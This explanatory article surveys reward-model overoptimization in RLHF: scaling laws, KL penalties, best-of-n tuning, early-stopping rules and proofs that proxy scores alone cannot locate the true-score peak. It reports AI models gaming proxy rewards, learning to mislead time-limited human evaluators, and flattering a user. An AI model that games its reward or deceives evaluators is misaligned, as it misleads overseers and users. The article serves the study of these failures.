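# Can reward-model overoptimization be avoided without access to the true evaluation metric during training?

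## What is reward-model overoptimization, and what counts as access to the true metric?

Reward-model overoptimization occurs when further training raises a language model's score on a reward model but makes its answers worse by the standard its developers had in mind. Developers use a reward model because they usually cannot write down a formula for a good answer. They train the reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. This improves the answers at first, before overoptimization sets in. Researchers consider this an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

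The second model is the reward model. Its score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true metric (also called the true reward or ground truth), which is the standard the developers care about, such as careful human judgement of the answers. The model in training is called the policy, and reinforcement-learning researchers treat it as a probability distribution over outputs. The base policy is the same model before any optimization against the proxy.

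Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* distinguishes overoptimization from the related problem of overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on fresh examples of the task it was trained on, whereas an overoptimized model improves at that task, even on fresh prompts, but the task was slightly the wrong one. Scoring held-out prompts with the same reward model therefore won't reveal the problem. The obvious check is to measure the true metric, which is slow and expensive. Whether developers can avoid overoptimization without access to that metric depends largely on what counts as access.

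### From preference labels to a trained policy

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. RLHF is now one of several stages, which also include training on demonstrations and, in mathematics and code, on rewards that a program can check.

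Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the recipe to summaries of Reddit posts. A labeler reads a post and two summaries and picks the better summary. Each such choice is a preference label, and the team released about 65,000 of them. Their reward model is a language model with one extra output layer, which turns a post x and a summary y into a single number r(x, y). Training lowers the loss

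−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

where y⁺ is the summary the labeler chose, y⁻ is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The gap between two scores thus works as a forecast. A gap of 1 amounts to a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring summary, and a gap of 2 to an 88% chance. Only gaps matter, so the zero point is arbitrary and researchers put it wherever is convenient.

Next the policy generates summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Stiennon's team did not maximize r alone. They maximized

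r(x, y) − λ log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ],

where π is the policy and π₀ the base policy. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from the base policy's, and λ sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for this KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of summary, and it keeps outputs close to the sort on which the reward model trained.

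Best-of-n sampling is a cruder method that needs no further training of the policy. Developers draw n outputs from the base policy for the same prompt and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n means harder optimization. The usual formula for the resulting KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms, which gives 1.4 at n = 10 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. It can be derived by ranking all possible outputs by proxy reward on a scale from 0 to 1. A single draw is uniformly distributed on that scale, while the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ at rank u. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winning draws gives the formula.

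*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the true KL divergence. For example, if a model can only output 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the reward favours 1, the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below one, which is usually a safe assumption for long free-form answers.

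The decline appears when people judge the results. Stiennon's team trained a series of policies with different values of λ and asked labelers to compare their summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization produced ones that labelers liked much less than the reward model predicted. Under the heaviest optimization, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Its errors included a bias toward length. When labelers improved a summary with an edit that also shortened it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Such a bias may do little harm until training pushes the policy hard toward longer summaries.

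### The gold-model experiment

Human labels cost too much for anyone to draw such curves in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, as a stand-in for the true metric. They generated 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, always labeling the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and kept a tenth for validation. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and recorded the gold score as optimization proceeded.

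The gold score rose and then fell, and two simple curves described it well. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gold score, with the base policy's average set to zero. Then

- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d).

Roughly, α measures how much real improvement each unit of d brings at the start, and β measures how fast the improvement turns into loss. The reinforcement-learning curve has infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails close to the origin. The researchers chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they later collected data up to n = 60,000.

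A single prompt can illustrate overoptimization, though individual prompts are much noisier than the averages. When the policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, best-of-10 sampling selected "A sponge" and best-of-100 selected an answer about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

Larger proxy reward models had smaller β and so could be optimized further before the gold score declined. More labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

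The KL penalty result is the most relevant to remedies. In this setup, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty just made the policy stop at a smaller distance, much like early stopping (ending training before the proxy is fully maximized). Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could be sensitive to the algorithm's settings. If it holds, the penalty doesn't indicate where the gold score peaks, so someone has to choose λ, the penalty's strength.

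The researchers attribute the fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model can score length highly even at lengths where it no longer helps anyone. Ordinary noise would slow the rise in the true score but not reverse it. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and both the true score and the noise are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for noise. The expected true score then rises by only Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)) for each unit of proxy score. With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real, so the expected true score never falls.

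### Where the peak lies

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope α − 2βd is zero, at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, so the KL divergence is 4, and solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives n near 150. Lowering β to 0.2 moves the peak to d = 2.5, where the KL divergence is 6.25 and n is near 1,400.

| n | d | True score, β = 0.25 | True score, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
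| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 | 1.02 |

A modest change in β shifts the best n almost tenfold, because n grows exponentially in d². But guessing β wrong loses little of the gain. If developers believe β is 0.2 when it is 0.25, they will choose n = 1,400 and still get 94% of the available gain.

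The same mistake about β does much more harm in reinforcement learning, at least on the fitted curve. That curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With the same two pairs of numbers, used only as an illustration, the peaks are at d ≈ 20 and d ≈ 55. Developers who make the mistake stop at 55, where log d = 4 and the true score is 55 × (1 − 0.25 × 4) = 0, so they lose the entire improvement.

Gao and colleagues tried several functional forms on their gold-score data, kept the ones that fit best, and estimated α and β from the same kind of data. They also tried to model the proxy scores but could not get a satisfactory fit. The curves establish that a peak exists and has a regular shape, but a developer who lacks true scores can't use them to locate the peak in the current run.

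More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the exercise in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so each further gain needs a large multiple of the data. They also used the gold scores to locate each peak, and they leave human preferences to future work. Their theory suggests that developers with labels but no true scores could let the permitted KL divergence grow in proportion to log(pM), where p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. But p is a stylized quantity in a simplified model, and developers can't simply count it.

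### From the reward model to the labels, and from the labels to what people want

Experiments with a gold model define its score as the true metric. In ordinary practice, the proxy differs from the developers' aim in two ways. The reward model mispredicts what labelers would say, and what labelers say differs from what people want. Gao and colleagues state that their experiment covers only the first gap. A riddle in their paper illustrates the second. At n = 30,000, the winning answer was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, while the correct answer, a sponge, scored 0.48, so a policy that maximized the gold score perfectly would still get the riddle wrong.

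Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, directly measured the gap between labels and intent. They used tasks with known answers (questions about long passages and programming problems) and distinguished an output's correctness, a human evaluator's approval of it, and the reward used in training. Evaluators had 3 minutes per question and 10 per program. After training against a reward model built from the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, approval on the questions rose by 9.4 points. In programming, it rose by 14.3 points. Correctness hardly changed in either case. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted more of the wrong outputs afterwards, by 24.1 points on questions (with a reward model made specifically for that task) and by 18.3 points on programs.

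Developers who monitored these runs with the same evaluators would have seen steady progress. More frequent checks would not have helped, because they would have had the same flaw. The study's design somewhat favors this result, since the time limits are short and the programming reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, which the researchers chose to imitate how their evaluators worked. When the task is short and developers work closely with their labelers, the gap between their judgments can be small. Stiennon's labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

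Lambert cites an example from outside the laboratory, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, after an update in April 2025, flattered a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. Preference data that gives too much weight to supportive answers can reinforce such behaviour, and a more accurate reward model would then only reproduce that preference more faithfully. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note that other sources of reward also have flaws, since a program that checks only the final answer leaves the reasoning unchecked, and an AI judge that replaces human labelers introduces its own biases.

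The meaning of "access to the true metric" therefore depends on the setting. In a gold-model experiment, it means access to gold scores, and success there concerns only the gap between the reward model and the labels. In practice, it usually means access to human judgements, which vary in reliability.

### Levels of access

Developers can know more or less about the true metric, and the knowledge can enter at different times. From least to most:

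1. No true information. The developers have a base policy and a scoring rule, with no labels and no idea how wrong the rule might be. Strictly speaking, nobody who trains a reward model on human preferences is in this position.
2. An assumed error bound. The developers assume a limit on how far the proxy can depart from the truth, for example that the two differ by at most some fixed amount on average over the base policy's outputs. They measure nothing, but if the assumption is false, so is any guarantee they derive from it.
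3. Prior labels. People supplied preference labels before training began, and nobody adds more. Developers need not spend them all on the proxy. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who split their preference data in half and trained two reward models, one to supply the reward and one as a held-out judge, whose scores never enter the reward. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second.
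4. Tuning scores. The developers measure the true metric on some outputs and use the results to choose a setting or a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training).
5. Occasional queries. During training, the developers now and then measure the true metric on the current policy's outputs and adjust the run accordingly. Each measurement is a true-metric query.
6. Continual relabelling. People keep labelling fresh outputs from the current policy, and the developers keep retraining the reward model on them.

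Continual relabelling addresses the cause of the decline by updating the reward model's training data as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues did not test this experimentally, but they worked out what their curve implies for it under simplifying assumptions. They assume that a run of total distance d is split into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, that α and β stay the same, and that the distances add across rounds. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the sum exceeds the single-run score by βd log k. This gain grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, and the formula must break down once the rounds get very short.

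Using true scores to tune a method is a common and easily overlooked form of access to the true metric. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under fairly general conditions the true score in best-of-n changes direction at most once as n increases. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the turning point from outputs with both proxy and true scores. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine several models into one scoring rule and set the weights by querying the gold reward on up to n candidate outputs for each of a small number of prompts. Moskovitz and colleagues' constrained training caps a proxy at the point where further increases start to lower the true metric, and finding that point also requires true scores.

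### What "proxy-only" leaves open

When researchers say a method needs only the proxy, they generally mean that no true score enters the reward during training. The method can still depend on an assumed error bound, prior labels or tuning scores, because these are used before or after the run. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) states that its method needs no access to true reward "during policy optimization" and uses a hidden true reward only to evaluate the results afterwards. That claim is reasonable, but it does not imply that a developer with no true information could configure the method and know that it had worked.

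The KL penalty is probably the clearest case. Its formula contains only the proxy reward, the policy and the base policy. But when Stiennon's labelers compared policies trained with different values of λ, they were measuring the true score at each value. A developer who then picks the λ with the highest score has used human judgement to decide where to stop. A λ copied from an earlier paper still relies on human judgement, but of a different model trained against a different reward model. It may well be wrong for the new model, given how strongly the peak in true score depends on β.

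Tuning scores are still legitimate to use, and they may carry very little information. Choosing the best of ten checkpoints conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, about the true metric, though identifying the best one could take thousands of human judgements. Those few bits can still matter a great deal. In the reinforcement-learning example above, a one-bit choice between two stopping points made the difference between the full improvement and none of it.

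## How do current methods use the true metric to stop or limit training?

The most direct way to use the true metric is to keep measuring it during training. Developers pause at intervals, ask people to rate new outputs from the current policy, and stop once the ratings fall. They then go back to the checkpoint with the best ratings. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2023) calls this kind of early stopping "simple, yet expensive". Each check needs new ratings because training changes the policy's outputs. Some theorists instead derive a stopping point from an assumed limit on the proxy's error.

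*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a decline that such checks should catch. It trained a model on medical questions, using a proxy reward based on rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer), and tracked a gold score on a different set of health questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The proxy kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 points, which puts the final gold score at about 28%. The model therefore got slightly worse over more than half of the 600 training steps. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. A developer who saw only the proxy would have had no reason to stop either run.

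The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the final system with held-out human judgements, because a high reward-model score is not enough. A single test at the end can show that a model is bad, but developers can't tell whether an earlier checkpoint was better unless they saved it and test it too. Wang and colleagues report in their survey of reward hacking that retraining the reward model on new human labels also slows overoptimization, but by less each round.

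### A stopping rule in simulation

Ratings are noisy, so a single drop could be chance. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule that requires two drops in a row before the platform ends the run, frees its processors and keeps the best checkpoint. This is cruder than calculating how many ratings each check needs, but it is easy to apply.

The researchers tested the rule in a simulator of a cloud platform where many customers fine-tune models. For each RLHF run, the simulator generates evaluation scores from a formula they chose, without training a language model. In 60% of runs, the score peaks between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then declines. In the other 40%, it rises to the end, apart from noise. The stopping rule receives a new evaluation score after every 15% of the run and has no access to the label that marks a run as good or bad.

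| Stopping rule | Share of bad runs it stopped | Share of stopped runs that were bad (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Two drops in a row in the evaluation score (EvalStop) | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 57.0% |
| Stop every RLHF run at 65% of its length | 100% | 57.1% |

Zhang and colleagues also report false-positive rates of 1.5% for EvalStop and 64.5% for stopping at a fixed point. The fixed-point rule stops every RLHF run, so its rate among healthy RLHF runs would be 100%. The reported rates therefore seem to be shares of all jobs without overoptimization, including other kinds of fine-tuning on the platform. Among healthy RLHF runs alone, EvalStop's rate would be about 2.3%, still low.

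The rule saves much less computation when developers measure less often. It saved 24.1% of the planned computation with an evaluation after every 5% of training, but only 0.7% with one after every 30%, because few runs had time to show two drops before they ended. Requiring four drops instead of two reduced the number of jobs stopped from 93 to about 2 of the 200. When the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.01 to 0.12, precision fell from 100% to 81%, and the share of bad runs that the rule caught fell from 100% to 70%. Without any evaluation scores, the rule would never stop a run.

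A simulation like this can show how a rule behaves if the curves have the assumed shapes, but not whether real runs have those shapes. It also lets researchers vary the noise and the frequency of checks over far more runs than would be practical with real models. The loss-based rule's poor result was nearly built into the simulation, because the researchers made training loss level off over the same range in good and bad runs. Real loss curves might be more informative. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is to replay the rule on records of real training.

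The simulated noise is also independent from one check to the next. Real errors can persist across checks, for example if every check uses the same benchmark questions, and the researchers expect this to cause more false alarms. A more basic problem is that the simulator's evaluation score is designed to show the decline, whereas real evaluators can miss errors, as they did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

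### Capping each reward at its proxy point

Developers often combine several rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each may stop being useful at a different time, so a single early-stopping point may not suit them all. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore cap each reward separately at what they call its proxy point, the proxy score beyond which further increases lower the true metric.

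The experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and DailyDialog, a set of transcripts of human conversations. The model reads part of a conversation and writes the next utterance. One reward, METEOR, measures how closely the model's utterance matches the one in the transcript, counting synonyms as well as exact words. The other, the intent score, is 1 if a classifier puts both utterances in the same category, such as a question or a piece of information, and 0 otherwise.

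As a stand-in for the true metric, the researchers used the average of six automatic text measures rather than human ratings of the utterances. Three measured similarity to the original text, and three measured variety and length. They say they looked for measures to which Goodhart's law would apply and did not try to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore test whether a method finds a peak and stays there, but it gives no evidence about how common such peaks are.

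To find the proxy points, the researchers trained models on one reward at a time, with no KL penalty and five random seeds per reward. They measured the evaluation score during training and plotted it against the reward. In both plots the score rose and then fell, and they used the reward value at each peak as a proxy point.

Separate proxy points can mislead when the rewards are correlated. Training on METEOR also changes the intent score, so the best value for one reward depends on the value of the other. The researchers therefore pooled the measurements from all ten runs and fitted a degree-10 polynomial surface to the evaluation scores as a function of intent and METEOR. They took the highest point on this surface, excluding regions with little data, where the surface can rise sharply without evidence to support it. This joint point differed from the two separate proxy points, and training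 towards it worked better.

The joint point was a prediction from the fitted surface, and no single run had reached it. A degree-10 surface in two variables has at least 66 coefficients, so fitting it requires many measurements of the evaluation score. Collecting them is cheap with automatic text measures but would not be with human raters.

The next step is to train a policy that reaches but does not exceed the thresholds, which were 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR in the experiment. The version with the best final score keeps the policy as close as possible to the base policy while holding its average rewards exactly at both thresholds. Formally, it maximizes v₀ subject to v₁ = θ₁ and v₂ = θ₂, where v₀ is the negative of the KL divergence from the base policy, v₁ and v₂ are the policy's average rewards, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the thresholds.

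The researchers give each constraint an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and work with the expression

v₀ + μ₁(v₁ − θ₁) + μ₂(v₂ − θ₂).

Updates to the policy raise this expression, and updates to the multipliers μ₁ and μ₂ lower it. Suppose the intent score is 0.40. Then v₁ − θ₁ is −0.08, so the update increases μ₁ to lower the expression, which gives the policy more credit for intent. If the intent score overshoots to 0.52, the difference is positive and μ₁ falls. It can fall below zero, in which case the policy is penalized for a higher intent score. An ordinary combined reward has fixed weights, so it keeps pushing the score in the same direction.

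Moskovitz and colleagues compared this method with PPO on a fixed mixture of the two rewards and a KL penalty. To keep the comparison fair, they chose PPO's weights from ten preliminary runs, as many as they had used to find the proxy points, so the baseline also relied on the evaluation score. The constrained method still scored higher, and it was more stable when they trained three times longer than planned.

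The thresholds had to be accurate. When the researchers set both 10% too low, at about 0.43 and 0.21, the policy improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower evaluation score. When they set both 10% too high, at about 0.53 and 0.25, training gave too little weight to the KL term and pushed the rewards beyond the range where they were useful, so the evaluation score again ended lower. A developer who could not query the true metric would face this problem with any guessed threshold, because the multipliers steer the policy towards the supplied value whether or not the true metric peaks there.

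### Searching for the thresholds in a single run

Ten preliminary runs take a lot of compute, so Moskovitz and colleagues also devised a version that searches for thresholds during a single run. It uses Nelder-Mead search, a 1965 method that evaluates a function at chosen points without needing its gradients.

With two rewards, the search keeps three candidate pairs of thresholds, which form a triangle on the intent–METEOR plane. The policy trains towards each pair in turn, and the researchers query the evaluation score when the policy reaches it. The search then drops the worst pair and tries its mirror image on the far side of the other two. If the new pair scores very well, the search goes further in that direction. If it scores badly, the search tries a point closer in, and if that also fails, it shrinks the triangle towards the best pair.

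The search's first triangle had to lie near the base policy's scores, because no policy could reach some combinations, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. Each pair received at most one-eighth of the training steps. If a new pair fell within 5% of an old one, the search reused the earlier evaluation.

The search took 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten preliminary runs and a final one. If each pair used its full share of the steps, the run would contain only eight evaluations. But each evaluation is an average over many utterances, so eight evaluations by human raters could require thousands of judgements.

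The single-run version reached a strong evaluation score, but the test was fairly easy. The range of workable thresholds was small, so the starting triangle had a moderate chance of already containing a good pair. In one run, the search settled on a local peak instead of the highest one. The researchers say the method still needs testing with more than two rewards.

Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that every approach they tried, including their own, needs at least some access to the true metric. They suggest that well-funded developers could occasionally pause training and ask human evaluators. They say developers would ideally need no such access, but they call removing it "nontrivial" and offer no method.

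### Choosing n with HedgeTune

True scores are more useful in best-of-n sampling than in reinforcement learning because the policy doesn't change. Developers can score one pool of outputs and reuse those scores to estimate the result for many values of n. HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, reuses scores in this way.

Developers first collect outputs that have both a proxy score and a true score. They convert each proxy score to a rank u between 0 and 1. The expected true score is then an average over ranks, weighted by the best-of-n density n·uⁿ⁻¹. HedgeTune looks for the n at which the slope of this average is zero:

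∫₀¹ r(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

where r(u) is the average true score at rank u. The factor 1 + n log u is negative at low ranks and positive at high ones, because a larger n moves weight from low ranks to high ones. At the best n, moving a little more weight makes no difference to the true score.

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with an invented true score proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is an output's percentile under the proxy, written as a fraction. The score peaks at about the 92nd percentile and is zero at the top. When the proxy picks the best of n draws, the expected true score is proportional to n / ((n + 12)(n + 13)). If the best possible output scores 1, the average is 0.19 for a single draw, rises to 0.68 at n = 12 or 13, then falls to 0.27 at n = 100 and 0.03 at n = 1,000.

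The same approach can tune soft best-of-n, which chooses one of the n outputs at random but favors those with higher proxy scores. A parameter λ controls how strongly it favors them. At λ = 0 every output is equally likely, and at very large λ the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. In a synthetic test where the proxy misranked only the top 5% of outputs, tuned soft best-of-n achieved a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

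HedgeTune needs true scores only once, before deployment, but it is unclear how many are enough. In the main experiment, a gold reward model scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, about ten million in all. Human raters could score only a tiny fraction of that. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that an AI judge or a more expensive reward model could provide the scores. They add that developers who have only preference data can still look for a good setting by trial and error.

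Developers need true scores to tell what kind of curve they have. With some proxies in the experiment, the true score fell from the start, so the best choice was not to select at all. With others, it fell or stayed flat and then rose at large n, a pattern the researchers call "reward grokking". If the curve falls and then rises, its slope is zero at the worst n, so developers need to check the true scores as well as solve the equation for zero slope.

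Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Whether or Where?* that no finite pool of true scores can guarantee that the true score keeps rising once n exceeds the pool's size. At n = 64, about half of the selected outputs come from the top 1% of proxy scores, and a larger n concentrates selection in an even smaller top fraction. A proxy flaw confined to the top 0.1% would therefore affect few selections at n = 32 but most at n = 1,000.

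Gui and colleagues also examined real pools of 32 labelled responses per prompt, on five tasks and with several reward models. Declines in the true score were rare, and all occurred in code generation. For most combinations of task and reward model, capping n below 32 would have gained nothing, but a developer would need the labels to know that.

### Choosing weights with SLOP

HedgeTune uses true scores to decide how strongly to select on one proxy. Wang and colleagues, a team at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, use them to decide how much to rely on each of several models. Their method, SLOP (sharpened logarithmic opinion pool), gives each output the combined score

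ω₁s₁ + ω₂s₂ + … + ωₘsₘ,

where sᵢ is the score from model i and ωᵢ is its weight. A score can come from a reward model, or it can be the logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to the output. All weights start at one. The algorithm then adjusts them by gradient ascent to raise the average gold score on a small calibration set.

A reward model's weight can become negative, which helps when the model is wrong so often that a low score is a good sign. The weight became negative on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, when an artificial proxy had an accuracy below about 40%. HedgeTune is roughly the special case in which the language model's weight stays at one and the proxy's weight can't go below zero, so it can only give such a bad proxy a weight of zero.

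SLOP makes all its gold queries before deployment. It needs up to k × n of them for k calibration prompts with n candidate outputs each. If a program can compare outputs with a reference answer, k reference answers are enough. Wang and colleagues calibrated on 200 ScienceQA questions and tested on 4,041 others. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they calibrated on 200 and tested on 1,119. They sampled up to 200 candidates per problem, so 200 reference answers could replace up to 40,000 gold queries.

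In the mathematics experiment, the researchers also compared calibrated weights with uncalibrated weights fixed at one. Four small language models scored the candidates. The accuracies below are averages over different numbers of candidates.

| Model that wrote the candidates | No selection | Equal weights | Calibrated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 55.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 56.0% | 66.0% |
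| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 71.6% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.3% | 84.3% |

Combining the models helped even without true scores. Calibration added another 5 to 10 points for the three weaker writers but none for the strongest. A developer with no reference answers could use equal weights, but would not know whether those weights were close to the best available or 10 points worse.

Calibration was less reliable when the same researchers and two collaborators applied it to robots in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu et al., 2026). A robot-control model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a simulator with deliberate errors scored each one for safety and progress. The researchers calibrated the weights on these two scores using scores from an accurate simulator.

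In one group of human-safety tasks, the robot safely completed 82% of episodes when the original weights were used with 30 candidates, but only 70% with 75. With calibrated weights, the share rose from 80% to 86%. Across 57 tasks held out of calibration, the same kind of simulator error left little room for improvement, and safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%. With a different kind of error, calibration reduced safe completion and increased safety violations. Khattar and colleagues conclude that "calibration is not a general fix".

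One reason is that new weights can't correct a wrong prediction. The researchers also tried keeping only the candidate movements that the simulator predicted to be safe, then choosing the one with the most progress. The number of selected movements that were actually unsafe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. A larger pool contained more unsafe movements that the simulator scored as both safe and useful. Removing those errors would require a better simulator, or an accurate check of the chosen movement before the robot carries it out.

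### Overoptimizing the evaluation score

A developer who picks a checkpoint, threshold or weight for its high evaluation score is also mildly optimizing that score. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest of ten normally distributed errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the top-rated checkpoint will look about 3 points better than it is. Fresh ratings of the chosen checkpoint would correct this. Gui and colleagues take a similar precaution by choosing their cap on n with half of their labelled data and measuring its benefit on the other half.

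Fresh ratings don't help if the evaluation has a consistent bias. Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that even an independent evaluation is imperfect, and that researchers should state what it measures instead of assuming it is always correct. Wahi describes a prompt change that raised an AI judge's pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt made the system use the judge's preferred vocabulary but did not make it more precise at identifying defects. A developer who used that pass rate to decide when to stop would have seen a large improvement and continued.

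## Can the proxy score alone show where the true score peaks?

The proxy score alone can't show where the true score peaks unless developers assume something about how the proxy goes wrong. Suppose outputs have the same proxy scores in two possible worlds but different true scores. A training run that uses only proxy scores goes the same way in both worlds, so a stopping rule based only on that run ends training at the same point in both. If the true score peaks at a different point in each world, the rule is wrong in at least one of them.

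For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the two worlds differ only in the true value of answer C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Proxy score | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| True value in the bad-C world | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| True value in the good-C world | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 |

Developers train the policy on the proxy score with a KL penalty of strength λ. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/λ), where π₀ is the base policy and r is the proxy score. So 1/λ measures how strongly training optimizes the proxy score. The policy equals the base policy when 1/λ is zero, and its probability of giving answer C approaches 1 as 1/λ grows without limit.

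| 1/λ | Probability of C | Average proxy score | True score, bad-C world | True score, good-C world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0.754 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.845 |
| 29 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.899 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.912 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 0.935 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 | 0.950 |

Training first moves probability from B to A, because A's proxy score is much higher. C's proxy score beats A's by only 0.02, so probability moves to C more slowly. In the bad-C world the true score peaks near 1/λ = 29 and later falls far below its starting value, while in the good-C world it never falls. But the proxy scores, losses, gradients, KL divergence and answers are the same in both worlds. Best-of-n sampling has the same problem, because the best n is 4 in the bad-C world, but a larger n is always better in the good-C world.

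As 1/λ increases, the average true score changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy score and true value under the current policy. In the bad-C world, the true score peaks where this covariance reaches zero. Developers know the proxy scores and can sample from the policy, but they can't compute the covariance without true values.

Whether stopping early is the safest choice depends on the numbers. In this example, stopping at 29 loses only 0.05 in the good-C world, whereas never stopping loses 0.46 in the bad-C world. In some other worlds with the same proxy scores, stopping at 29 is the worst choice.

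### Mirrored worlds

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of the two-worlds argument. The agent observes a reward that may differ from the true one. For any such world, one can construct a mirrored world by replacing each true reward x with 1 − x and adjusting the corruption so that the agent still observes the same rewards. Whatever the agent does, its average true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so behavior that earns a high true reward in one world earns a low one in the other.

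Regret measures an agent's failure as the difference between the most true reward it could have earned and what it did earn. If the observed reward can be corrupted in any way, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

In the mirror of the bad-C world, the true values of A, B and C are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. The average true score starts at 0.257, falls to its lowest point of 0.138 at 1/λ = 29, which is the best stopping point in the bad-C world, then rises to 0.6 as the policy moves to C. At any stopping point, the regrets in the two worlds add up to 0.462, so every proxy-only stopping rule has a regret of at least 0.231 in one of them. Not training at all doesn't avoid this, since its regret is 0.119 in the bad-C world and 0.343 in the mirror.

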